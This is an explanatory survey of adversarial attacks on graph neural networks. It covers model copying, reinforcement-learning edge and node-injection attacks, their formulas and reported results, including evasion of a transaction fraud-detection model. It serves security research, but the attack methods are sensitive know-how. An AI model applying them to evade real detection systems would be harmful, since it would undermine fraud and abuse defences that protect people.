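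*Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) tests an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, sees only predicted labels and can query just 5% of the nodes. Like APPNP, the attacker's copy starts from each node's own features, so it still works for queried nodes with no visible neighbours. With 135 queries on Cora, fidelity was 74–76% for all four victims (GCN, GAT, APPNP and GraphSAGE). With 687 queries on Computers, it was 73% for the GAT and 86–89% for the others. On both graphs, fidelity was about one percentage point higher for the APPNP victim, whose design the copy shares, than for the GCN.

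Neither study's research questions cover whether a faithful copy is also a good surrogate for attacks. Song and colleagues mention attacks that transfer from the copy to the victim as a motive for copying, but their experiments measure the copying itself and how well it evades defences.

Two of the results suggest that fidelity could be a poor guide. Song and colleagues looked separately at nodes where the victim's two most likely classes were within 20 percentage points of each other, which are the easiest nodes to attack. On Cora, the copies agreed with the victims on only 33–42% of these nodes, while picking at random between the victim's top two classes would agree about half the time. Zhao and colleagues tested copies of victims with watermarks, which are planted responses to secret inputs. With one type of watermark on Computers, copies typically agreed with the victim on 84% of ordinary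 nodes but reproduced none of the planted responses. A planted response is more arbitrary than a natural weakness, so attacks may carry over better than watermarks do. Neither study reports testing this by altering a graph to fool the copy and then running the victim on it.

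## How is attacking a graph turned into a reinforcement learning problem?

An attacker who can query the victim doesn't need to train a surrogate model to imitate it. The attacker can edit the graph, see how the victim responds, and use the response to choose better edits. Reinforcement learning is a systematic way to do this, with rewards based on the responses. An attack avoids the errors of a mismatched surrogate only if its rewards come from the victim itself.

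### States, actions, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here, the attacker's program) learns by acting and receiving rewards. Six terms describe its task:

| Term | General meaning | In a graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation the agent faces | The graph as edited so far, and the target |
| Action | A choice the agent can make | One edit, such as adding an edge |
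| Reward | A number the agent receives after acting | A score based on a model's response to the edited graph |
| Episode | One run from start to finish | A series of edits that ends when the budget runs out |
| Policy | A rule for choosing actions in each state | How the attacker picks the next edit |
| Value | The total reward to expect from here on | How promising a half-finished attack is |

The task is a Markov decision process (MDP) if what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Attacks on a trained victim fit this well, because the victim's output depends on the edited graph and not on the order of the edits. Strictly, the state should also include the number of edits left, since a half-finished attack is useless without enough edits to finish it.

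### Why an answer is enough

A gradient attack differentiates the victim's loss with respect to the edges. A reinforcement learning attack differentiates only the agent's own policy or value estimates. Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ makes edit $a$ in state $s$, and let $R$ be the total reward for an episode. The gradient of the expected reward is

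$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The victim affects this formula only through the number $R$, so the attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging over many episodes, without knowing how the victim produced its answers.

For example, suppose the agent makes edit A with probability $p$ and edit B otherwise. Only A fools the victim, which gives a reward of 1. The expected reward is $p$, so its derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Trial and error gives the same result. At $p = 0.5$, half of the episodes use A, and each contributes $1 \times 1/p = 2$. The others get no reward and contribute 0, so the average is 1.

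Methods that adjust the policy in this way are called policy gradient methods. Q-learning instead estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest value. After each action it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the best value available in the next state, and it needs only a number from the victim.

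### A first edit that does nothing alone

Suppose an attacker controls an account, P, and wants the victim model to misclassify another account, T. The attacker can add two links, both involving P. Accounts T, P and C each have a feature of 1, account B has a feature of −8, and none has any links yet. The victim model averages each account's feature with those of its neighbours, does this twice, and uses the sign of the result as the class.

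T starts with a value of 1. Linking P to B alone doesn't change that because neither is connected to T, and linking T to P alone doesn't because both have a feature of 1. With both links, P's value after one round is $(1 + 1 - 8)/3 = -2$, and T's value after two rounds is $(1 - 2)/2 = -0.5$, so the victim misclassifies T. Yet the gradient for each link is zero in the original graph, so an attacker who ranks single edges by gradient would have to guess the first edit, even with full access to the victim.

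Q-learning can solve this with a reward only at the end of the episode, 1 if the victim misclassifies T and −1 if it doesn't. Let all the estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the agent links P to B and then T to P in three episodes, its estimates change as follows:

| After episode | Value of linking P to B first | Value of then linking T to P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
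| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first episode, only the final edit gets credit. In the second, the next state after the opening edit has a value of 0.5, and the update credits the opening edit with half of that. With more episodes, both estimates approach 1. The value of opening with a link from P to C falls towards −1 once the agent has tried both ways of continuing, since neither works.

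### RL-S2V picks an edge one end at a time

Dai and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called RL-S2V. Each episode has a fixed number of edge changes, and the agent can use any it doesn't need on dummy edges. The final reward is 1 if the victim's label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and every earlier edit gets 0. If the attacker can see the victim's confidence scores, the final reward can be the victim's loss instead. Dai and colleagues also tried an actor-critic method, which trains a policy and a value estimate together, but found Q-learning more stable.

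The main difficulty is the number of possible actions. On Cora, the agent would have to score about 3.67 million pairs of nodes before every edit. RL-S2V instead picks one end of the edge, $u$, and then the other, $v$, using two linked value functions:

$$Q_1(s_t, u) = \max_v Q_2(s_t, u, v), \qquad Q_2(s_t, u, v) = r_t + \max_{u'} Q_1(s_{t+1}, u').$$

The value of choosing $u$ is the value of the best edge that $u$ could be part of. The agent now needs about 5,400 scores per edit, one for each of Cora's 2,708 nodes at each of the two choices. This shortcut depends on $Q_1$ being accurate, because if $Q_1$ underestimates a node's value, the agent never considers that node's edges.

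No table could hold a value for every possible graph, so RL-S2V predicts the values with a neural network. The network first computes a vector for each node with structure2vec, an early GNN:

$$\mu_v^{(k)} = \text{relu}\left(W_3\, x_v + W_4 \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \mu_u^{(k-1)}\right).$$

The vectors start at zero, $x_v$ holds the node's features, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is its set of neighbours, and relu sets negative numbers to zero. To score a node, the network combines the node's vector with a vector for the whole state. The state's vector is the sum of all the node vectors in an attack on a whole graph, or the sum over the nodes near the target, joined to the target's own vector, in an attack on one node. The scores depend on a node's features and surroundings rather than its identity, so the agent can apply what it has learned to graphs it has never seen.

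### What RL-S2V achieved in 2018

One set of tests used 15,000 random graphs, each with one, two or three connected components (separate pieces). The victim, also a structure2vec model, had to predict the number of components. The attacker could not change the true number. The table shows the victim's accuracy on graphs of 40–50 nodes for different numbers of message-passing rounds.

| Attack | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
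|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 96.2% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Random edits | 73.6% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 85.7% |
| Gradient, full access | 73.9% | 64.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Genetic algorithm, using scores | 59.5% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 42.5% |
| RL-S2V, using labels only | 61.0% | 59.2% | 58.7% | 49.5% |

RL-S2V lowered the victim's accuracy more with labels alone than the gradient attack did with full access. Dai and colleagues suggest that the gradient attack did poorly because the victim pools all the graph's nodes into one vector, which makes most of the gradients similar. On graphs of 15–20 nodes, RL-S2V lowered accuracy more than in the table when the victim used two or three rounds, but less when it used four or five. With five rounds, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.3%.

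The agent could also attack graphs it had never queried the victim about. On 150 new graphs of 40–50 nodes, it cut the five-round victim's accuracy from 98.7% to 44.7%, while random edits cut it to 87.3%. The victim therefore makes consistent mistakes that an agent can learn and exploit on other graphs. But the attacker's value network and the victim shared a design, which may have made those mistakes easier to learn.

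Other tests were attacks on GCNs that classify nodes. The Finance dataset is a network of about 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards, in which the victim model is used to detect abnormal transactions. The attacker could delete one edge within two steps of each target node.

| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | PubMed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 81.0% | 79.9% | 88.7% |
| Random deletion | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
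| Gradient, full access | 63.0% | 71.3% | 72.4% | 86.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | 63.7% | 71.2% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| RL-S2V | 62.7% | 71.2% | 72.8% | 85.4% |
| Every deletion tried | 62.5% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V comes within a percentage point of the best possible result on all four networks, but this is a weak test of reinforcement learning. The attacker makes only one edit, so there is no delayed reward, and it has few enough options to try them all. The tests also don't need the two-step choice of an edge, because the agent never has to search all pairs of nodes in the network. On new targets that it could not query, the agent lowered accuracy on Cora from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop from trying every deletion, which lowered accuracy to 70.8%.

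### ReWatt moves edges instead of adding them

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, changed the agent's action from adding or deleting an edge to rewiring one. Their agent, ReWatt, removes an edge between two nodes and links one of them to a node that was two steps away. This keeps the number of edges the same and is less likely to break the graph apart. In graphs from the online forum Reddit, the average number of separate pieces rose from 2.6 to 3.0 after successful ReWatt attacks, and to 5.2 after the same number of edge additions and deletions.

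ReWatt learns by policy gradient. For each rewiring, it chooses an edge, then which end of the edge to keep, then a new neighbour for that end. It then queries the victim for a label, which determines the reward. If the label has changed, the reward is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the reward is $-1/K$, where $K$ is the maximum number of rewirings allowed.

The table shows the percentage of graphs whose label each attack changed. The victims were GCNs that classify whole graphs, and the columns give the number of rewirings allowed. RL-S2V could make two edge changes for every rewiring.

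| Graphs | Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 12 classes | ReWatt | 14.4 | 21.6 | 23.4 |
| Reddit, 12 classes | RL-S2V | 9.5 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| Reddit, 5 classes | ReWatt | 9.0 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Reddit, 5 classes | RL-S2V | 4.5 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| IMDB (films), 3 classes | ReWatt | 23.0 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| IMDB (films), 3 classes | RL-S2V | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The advantage is large only on IMDB. On the five-class Reddit data, the two attacks tied with two or three rewirings, and the gap with one rewiring comes from only four or five graphs in a test set of about 100.

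The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) credits ReWatt's advantage partly to its rewards after every rewiring. But until the label changes, every rewiring earns the same penalty, which doesn't distinguish promising edits from useless ones and mostly trains the agent to finish quickly.

The size of the penalty matters. With $-1/K$ per step, the total penalty for a failed episode is 1 on a graph of any size. With a fixed penalty of 0.5 per step, the total for a failed episode of 30 rewirings would be 15, so failures on large graphs would probably dominate the learning. When Ma and colleagues used the fixed penalty and allowed rewirings of up to 3% of the edges, the success rate on the 12-class Reddit graphs fell from 38.7% to 31.1%.

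### NIPA adds nodes and learns from a surrogate

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applies Q-learning to poisoning. Its attack, NIPA, adds fake nodes to the graph before the victim trains on it. In each action, the agent picks a fake node, links it to any other node, and chooses the fake node's label, which becomes part of the victim's training data. With 28 fake nodes on Cora-ML, making these three choices one at a time instead of all at once reduces the number of options to score from about 556,000 to about 2,900.

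After each action, NIPA's attacker trains a surrogate GCN on the poisoned graph and checks its accuracy on a set of validation nodes. The reward is 1 if accuracy has fallen and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues didn't use the accuracy itself as the reward because it often barely changes from one step to the next, which made learning unstable. The drawback is that a link that causes one error gets the same reward as a link that causes fifty.

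The attacker has little choice but to use a surrogate here. An evasion attack can test a thousand edited graphs on the same trained victim, but a poisoning attack would need the victim to be retrained after every trial, which an attacker can't expect in practice. NIPA's edits therefore still have to transfer from the surrogate to the victim, so Jin and colleagues have good reason to list it as gray-box.

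The final victim in the tests was also a GCN, so the tests don't measure how much a mismatch between models would weaken the attack. The table shows the victim's accuracy on Cora-ML, which was 85.4% without an attack. The fast gradient attack (FGA) needed some adapting because fake nodes start without any links.

| Attack | 1% fake nodes | 5% fake nodes | 10% fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 84.0% | 82.0% | 75.6% |
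| FGA, adapted | 82.1% | 79.5% | 76.2% |
| NIPA with random labels | 80.4% | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| NIPA | 79.0% | 74.6% | 69.8% |

Most of NIPA's advantage comes from where it places the links. Choosing the labels as well helped in all 12 comparisons (three networks at four budgets), but only by 0.7 to 2.3 points. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) left NIPA out of its comparisons, partly because no code had been released and adapting the attack would have meant redesigning its MDP.

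### Continuous actions on a changing graph

Some of the best-developed reinforcement learning methods come from robotics, where actions are continuous quantities such as forces. *Reinforcement Learning-based Black-Box Evasion Attacks to Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adapts one of these methods, soft actor-critic, to changing a graph's edges. The victim model, DyGCN, predicts the links in the next snapshot of a graph from the previous ten. It applies a GCN to each snapshot and uses a neural network with memory to combine the results.

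The attack first lists the 30% of nodes with the most edges and the 30% with the fewest. At each step it deletes an edge between two of the most connected nodes and adds one between two of the least connected. To choose them, the policy network outputs the mean and spread of a bell-shaped distribution, draws numbers from it and rounds them to positions in the lists. If it draws 41.3 and 7.8, for example, it picks the nodes at positions 41 and 8. The method also rewards the agent for varying its choices, to encourage exploration.

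With this design the policy outputs a few numbers instead of a score for every pair. But continuous control works best when nearby actions have similar effects, as when a slightly larger force moves a robot arm slightly further. Nodes with adjacent numbers, such as 41 and 42, may have nothing in common.

The attacker calculates the reward by querying the victim. If a step increases the number of wrong predictions, the agent receives the resulting drop in the victim's F1 score, a measure of prediction quality with a maximum of 1. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the number of snapshots under attack, which was 10 in the main tests. The whole attack lowered F1 by at most 0.30, so the penalty for one useless step is more than 30 times the largest total drop. The agent therefore probably learns much more about avoiding useless steps than about finding the best ones. The attacker also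 needs to know the true future links during training to count the wrong predictions.

In the main tests, the agent could change 2% of the edges in each snapshot. These are the victim's F1 scores:

| Attack | Haggle (contacts measured by wireless devices) | Hypertext (conference contacts) | Trapping (voles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 0.558 | 0.650 |
| Random edits anywhere | 0.947 | 0.553 | 0.551 |
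| Random edits within the two groups | 0.935 | 0.536 | 0.502 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.832 | 0.465 | 0.354 |

On Trapping, random edits within the two groups did half as much damage as the trained agent's edits. Learning made a much bigger difference on the two contact networks. The evidence is limited, though, because the study trained the agent on five examples per network, tested it on five others, and compared it only with random edits.

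### HeteroKRLAttack searches around the agent's choice

In a heterogeneous graph, the agent can use the node types to divide up its options. *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (Gao and Xiao, 2024) attacks HAN, a model designed for such graphs. To make HAN misclassify a paper, for instance, the policy first chooses between authors and research fields, then picks a node of that type. If the paper is already linked to that node, the attack deletes the link. Otherwise, it adds one. The reward is 10 if HAN misclassifies the target. If not, the reward is HAN's loss, which the attacker needs confidence scores and the target's true label to compute.

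Even one type can have thousands of nodes, so Gao and Xiao added a step called Top-K, which finds the nodes most similar to the agent's choice and tries them on the victim. If one causes a misclassification, the attack uses it. Otherwise, it uses the one that changes the output most. The table shows HAN's accuracy after one and five edits per target.

| Attack | ACM | IMDB | DBLP |
|---|---|---|---|
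| None | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| Random deletions | 93% / 39% | 69% / 53% | 83% / 74% |
| Agent alone | 56% / 32% | 43% / 14% | 51% / 12% |
| Agent with Top-K | 33% / 17% | 17% / 1% | 49% / 6% |

Gao and Xiao use Top-K only after training, so it doesn't make learning easier, though they describe it as a way to reduce the number of actions. It works more like a small exhaustive search around the agent's guess, covering 0.5% of the nodes of the chosen type. On ACM, that is about 87 authors, and each one needs a query.

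The agent alone makes one choice per edit, so some of Top-K's gain may come from having more tries. A fairer comparison would give another attack 87 random candidates per edit, but the study compared against only random edits and edits guided by how often a node lies on shortest paths. On ACM with five edits, the agent alone was only 7 points better than random deletions.

### Sparse rewards and the cost of queries

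A reward is sparse if most episodes give the agent no useful signal. In the example with accounts T, P, B and C, two of the six possible edit sequences succeed, so the agent soon finds one by chance. If only one sequence in 10,000 worked, the agent would need about 10,000 random episodes to succeed once, and every episode before that would end with the same −1.

Rewards based on confidence scores help because they distinguish failed attempts that came close from those that did not. HeteroKRLAttack's reward rises with the victim's loss even when an edit fails. But such a reward would not rise when the agent links P to B, because that link alone does not change the victim's output for T. The agent would still need the value update to pass credit back from the later edit.

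Each trial also uses at least one query. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) reran RL-S2V on the connected-components task and got final accuracy similar to the original result. Its own search needed far fewer queries, partly because RL-S2V must train its policy on a separate set of graphs. Random edits were also a very strong baseline when given enough queries, so comparisons that allow them only one try, as many of those above do, overstate the trained agent's advantage. In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a reinforcement learning attack needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries as the proposed method for comparable success.

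Training the agent can be worthwhile if the attacker has many targets, because the agent can attack new ones without further queries. An attacker with a single target still has to do all the training but doesn't benefit from the agent's ability to attack others.

An attacker who cannot query the victim can reward something other than its answers. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, built an agent called TANDIS that tries to change which nodes lie near the target. If $N$ and $N'$ are the sets of nodes within a few steps of the target before and after the edits, the distortion is

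$$1 - \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}.$$

If a target starts with four nearby nodes, loses one and gains five, the distortion is $1 - 3/9 = 0.67$. Finding the edits that maximize this quantity is NP-hard, so TANDIS uses Q-learning, with a reward after each edit based on an approximation of the distortion. TANDIS uses no labels and no predictions from the victim or a surrogate. It assumes that a large change in the neighbourhood will change the victim's prediction. This assumption can fail if the new neighbours resemble the old ones.

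### When the agent has to learn again

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* that RL-S2V and ReWatt have to be retrained for each new budget because they evaluate an edit by the final result. In the example above, linking P to B is an excellent first edit if two are allowed, but useless if only one is. Sharma and colleagues avoid retraining by rewarding each edit for the distortion it adds, which lets one trained network serve all budgets.

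A new victim is a bigger problem, because the trained policy reflects the mistakes of one particular model. The same training procedure can work on any architecture that the attacker can query, but if the attacker reuses the policy without retraining, the old model becomes a surrogate for the new victim and the transfer problem returns. The tests of RL-S2V, ReWatt, the dynamic-graph attack and HeteroKRLAttack described here all attacked the same model that had supplied the agent's rewards. They show that the agents could learn a model's weaknesses without gradients, but not whether those weaknesses carry over to another architecture.

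## Does reinforcement learning cope with unknown architectures when it adds nodes?

Several papers on node injection query the victim instead of training a surrogate because the surrogate's architecture may not match the victim's. They test their agents on up to four architectures, and the agents do well on most of them. But each agent learns by querying the model it will later attack, so the results show that the training procedure works on different architectures, but not whether an agent trained on one architecture can attack another.

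### Why a new node is a harder choice than a new edge

To flip one edge on Cora, an attacker picks from about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. A new node needs features as well as links. If it can have 20 of 1,000 possible features, there are more than $10^{41}$ combinations, as *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* points out. NIPA, the poisoning attack from the previous section, avoided this search by drawing its fake nodes' features at random around the average. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) argues that this makes NIPA weak as an evasion attack, where the new node can only do harm through the features it passes on.

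The effect of a new node's features also depends on its links, and vice versa. If we ignore changes in link counts, a new node with feature $x$ and a link of strength $a$ adds roughly $awx$ to the target's score, where $w$ is the victim's weight for that feature. The derivative of this term is $wx$ with respect to $a$ and $aw$ with respect to $x$. Both are zero when the node has no features or links, so an attacker who starts with such a node can't use them to choose either.

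The type of feature also matters. Cora and Citeseer record whether a word is present, so the attacker has to add whole words, and gradients handle the jump from 0 to 1 poorly, as they do with edges. Continuous features, as in PubMed, suit gradients better, but they are harder for an attacker who relies on queries, because the attacker must choose both which features to change and how much to change them.

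Adding a single node can be enough to mislead a model. Tao and colleagues used a model's gradients to adjust the added node's features and its only link together. A GCN then misclassified 100% of the targets in a Reddit network, 98.6% in a network of products and 95.0% in Citeseer. This method starts from scratch for every target, so they also trained a network, G-NIA, that produces an attack about 500 times faster. Later papers use G-NIA as a surrogate-based method to compare with reinforcement learning.

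### How G2A2C builds a node and links it

The 2022 paper on black-box node injection introduced an agent called GA2C, later renamed G2A2C. It is an actor-critic method: the actor is a policy that chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. An attack on one target goes as follows:

1. The actor reads the target's neighbourhood with a small GCN of its own and gives every possible feature a score. It averages this score with the feature's frequency among the nearby nodes, so that the new node will look plausible.
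2. It adds random noise to the scores and rounds the results to 0 or 1, which gives the new node its features.
3. Another part of the actor scores every existing node as a possible neighbour, with a bonus for nodes already linked to the target, and draws one link at random according to the scores.
4. The attacker queries the victim. The reward is the rise in the victim's loss, measured against its original prediction, with a bonus if the predicted class changes.
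5. The agent adds more links, and then more nodes, until the class changes or the budget runs out.

Rounding has no useful derivative, so during training the agent ignores it and passes gradients straight through its own networks.

The critic makes learning less noisy. Suppose the actor chooses action A with probability $p = 0.5$ and action B otherwise, with rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B. The expected reward is $10 + p$, so its derivative is 1. With the policy gradient formula from the previous section, an episode with A contributes $11/0.5 = 22$ and an episode with B contributes $-10/0.5 = -20$. These average to the correct derivative, but the agent needs many episodes to estimate it accurately. If the critic predicts a reward of 10.5 and the agent uses only the difference between the actual and predicted rewards, A contributes $0.5/0.5 = 1$ and B contributes $-(-0.5)/0.5 = 1$, so each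 episode gives the correct derivative.

The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is called the advantage. The actor minimizes

$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward collected from step $t$ onwards, with later rewards discounted, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. An action that did better than expected becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely, even if its reward was positive. The critic learns by reducing its own prediction error, and a further penalty keeps the number of features close to the budget.

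### What G2A2C achieved against a GCN

The 2022 tests attacked only a GCN. The table gives the GCN's accuracy after the attacker added one and then three nodes per target. AFGSM uses a model's gradient to approximate the best features and links, and in these tests both it and G-NIA relied on a surrogate model.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
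| Random features and links | 81.1% / 80.2% | 70.2% / 69.1% | 79.0% / 77.2% |
| GA2C's features, random links | 78.2% / 75.8% | 68.2% / 63.1% | 74.4% / 70.9% |
| Random features, GA2C's links | 78.8% / 76.3% | 68.8% / 64.4% | 75.3% / 71.5% |
| AFGSM | 74.6% / 66.3% | 65.2% / 54.8% | 71.5% / 59.3% |
| G-NIA | 75.2% / 69.3% | 65.7% / 55.3% | 70.2% / 57.2% |
| GA2C | 70.8% / 57.1% | 62.6% / 51.8% | 61.3% / 52.8% |

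The mixed rows show that GA2C's features and links are much more effective together. With three nodes added to Cora, its features alone lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and its links alone by 5.2, but together they lowered it by 24.4.

GA2C beat the better surrogate attack by 3 to 9 points in every column. Since the victim was a GCN, these gains don't show how either kind of attack handles an unfamiliar architecture.

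In the ablations, the attack was much weaker when the agent was rewarded only for changes in accuracy. The GCN kept 71.3% accuracy on Cora instead of 57.1%, because most single edits don't change a class and so earned no reward. When the top-scoring features were chosen directly instead of by noisy rounding, accuracy stayed at 69.5%. Removing the bonus for the target's neighbours slowed training but barely changed the final result.

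### G2-SNIA compared with full access

*Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence about architecture. Its agent, G2-SNIA, adds one node with a single link to the target. It has to make the victim assign the target to a class the attacker has chosen, which is harder than causing just any error.

With the link fixed, G2-SNIA only has to choose the features, which it picks one word at a time without repeats. This turns a choice among $10^{41}$ or more combinations into a series of choices among a few thousand words. After each word, the reward is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that the victim assigns to the chosen class.

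G2-SNIA trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that reuses each batch of trials for several updates. Reuse saves queries, but the policy could drift too far from the one that produced the trials. PPO prevents this by limiting how much an update can gain from changing an action's probability. If $\rho$ is the new probability divided by the old one and $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, the agent maximizes

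$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.9,\, 1.1)\,\hat{A}\big).$$

For a good action that had a probability of 20%, the incentive to raise it stops at 22% until the agent collects new trials.

Chen and colleagues attacked a GCN and three of its variants. SGCN is a simplified GCN, TAGCN combines information from several distances in each layer, and GCNII is a deep model that keeps mixing in each node's original features. They compared G2-SNIA with GB-FGSM, which also adds one word at a time but picks the word with the largest gradient. They ran GB-FGSM both on a surrogate, the linear GCN that Nettack uses, and with full access to each victim. The table shows average success rates over Cora, Citeseer and DBLP, another citation network.

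| Victim | GB-FGSM, surrogate | G2-SNIA, queries | GB-FGSM, full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 76.4% | 77.9% | 78.2% |
| SGCN | 83.1% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| TAGCN | 68.1% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| GCNII | 54.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% |

GB-FGSM did about 2 points worse against the GCN and 9 points worse against GCNII when it used a surrogate. G2-SNIA recovered nearly all of that loss. The full-access column shows that GCNII is harder to attack even when the attacker has its gradients, which helps explain its lower numbers. Its resistance to G2-SNIA therefore doesn't mean that the agent failed to adapt to GCNII.

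The success rates overstate the effect of the attacks because they include targets that the victim already assigned to the chosen class. These targets are a seventh of the cases on Cora, a sixth on Citeseer and a quarter on DBLP. Matching GB-FGSM also does not mean that G2-SNIA found the best possible node, because GB-FGSM is greedy and a better search with full access could do more damage.

The agent also needs many queries. On Citeseer, G2-SNIA overtook the best surrogate attack on the GCN after four evaluation rounds. Each round covered 400 training cycles of 4,096 steps, with one query to the victim per step. That makes about 6.6 million queries in total, or about 1,100 for each pair of target and class, given 1,000 targets and six classes. Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as minimal compared with the number of possible feature sets, but the surrogate attacks made no queries.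 Of all the victims, the GCN took the most training to reach this point, probably because the surrogate resembles it and the surrogate attacks were therefore already strong.

### Zhao and Zhang's answer to architecture mismatch

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem that injection attacks become much weaker when the victim's architecture differs from the one the attacker assumed. Their agent, TEANI, resembles G2-SNIA. It uses PPO, adds features one at a time and links the new node to the target by default. It aims to cause any error, so its reward is the rise in the victim's loss after each feature, with a bonus for success. An extra training term encourages the new node to resemble its target. The agent stops when the victim's prediction changes, and in one example it needed only one feature.

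The table shows the percentage of nodes that each victim misclassified after the attacker added one node with one link. TDGIA is a surrogate attack that looks for structurally weak places to attach new nodes.

| Network and victim | No attack | G-NIA | TDGIA | G2A2C | TEANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 18.4% | 24.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 59.7% |
| Cora, GAT | 16.1% | 22.1% | 28.3% | 33.4% | 58.0% |
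| Cora, APPNP | 15.0% | 24.2% | 29.1% | 36.4% | 39.5% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 28.7% | 36.5% | 44.2% | 49.4% | 64.2% |
| Citeseer, GAT | 27.5% | 35.3% | 52.1% | 55.6% | 70.4% |
| Citeseer, APPNP | 24.3% | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| Cora-ML, GCN | 14.1% | 24.2% | 29.1% | 34.8% | 47.6% |
| Cora-ML, GAT | 16.1% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 37.1% |
| Cora-ML, APPNP | 15.3% | 23.7% | 28.7% | 34.1% | 36.4% |

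TEANI has the highest error rate in every row, even though it had a tighter limit on features than G2A2C, which could exceed the graph's average. Its lead over G2A2C depends heavily on the victim, ranging from 13 to 23 points on the GCN but only 0.5 to 3 points on APPNP. APPNP keeps mixing a node's original prediction back in, which may limit what any new neighbour can do. Without a full-access attack on APPNP, we can't tell whether TEANI came close to that limit or searched badly.

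The surrogate attacks in the table don't show the problem that motivated the paper, a loss of effectiveness when the victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's. On Cora, TDGIA raised the error rate by 11 points for the GCN, 12 for the GAT and 14 for APPNP. If the attacks used GCN surrogates, as is usual, they should have done best against the GCN.

TEANI's lead over G2A2C also can't come from avoiding a mismatch, since both agents query the victim. It must come from something else, such as choosing features one at a time, PPO or the amount of training. Zhao and Zhang vary the budget but don't remove parts of the method to test which parts matter. The GCN on Cora misclassified more than 90% of the nodes with five added nodes per target, and still misclassified more than 40% with a single added node limited to 10 features.

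### TIRBA chooses features and links together

G2A2C generates a new node's features before it chooses the links. TIRBA, the agent in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, is designed to coordinate the two steps. Its actor has one network for features and another for links. These networks exchange information halfway through, and both take the target's features as input. The agent then scores possible neighbours using the features it has just generated. Its critic compares the target's vector with the average of its original neighbours, because a successful attack should increase the difference between them.

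TIRBA also gets strong guidance on which features to use. It finds the class to which the victim assigns the second-highest probability for the target, averages the features of the nodes in that class, and raises the scores of the features that are common there. This is reasonable because that class is usually the easiest one to push the target into.

The tests used four victims and again allowed one node and one link. These are the error rates on Cora, where PGD is a gradient attack:

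| Victim | No attack | Random node | PGD | G2A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 19.8% | 23.7% | 48.0% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| SGC | 21.5% | 26.1% | 48.3% | 38.6% | 69.1% |
| APPNP | 31.4% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 34.1% | 68.7% |
| GAT | 21.0% | 22.0% | 44.8% | 26.5% | 51.1% |

TIRBA beat the next best attack by 4 to 26 points in all 16 comparisons across Cora, Citeseer, Cora-ML and PubMed. But the added node's only link always went to the target, so the agent had no links to choose, and these results can't show whether choosing features and links together helps. In a separate test with larger budgets, adding more links raised the error rate until it levelled off, but the test didn't compare choosing features and links together with choosing them separately.

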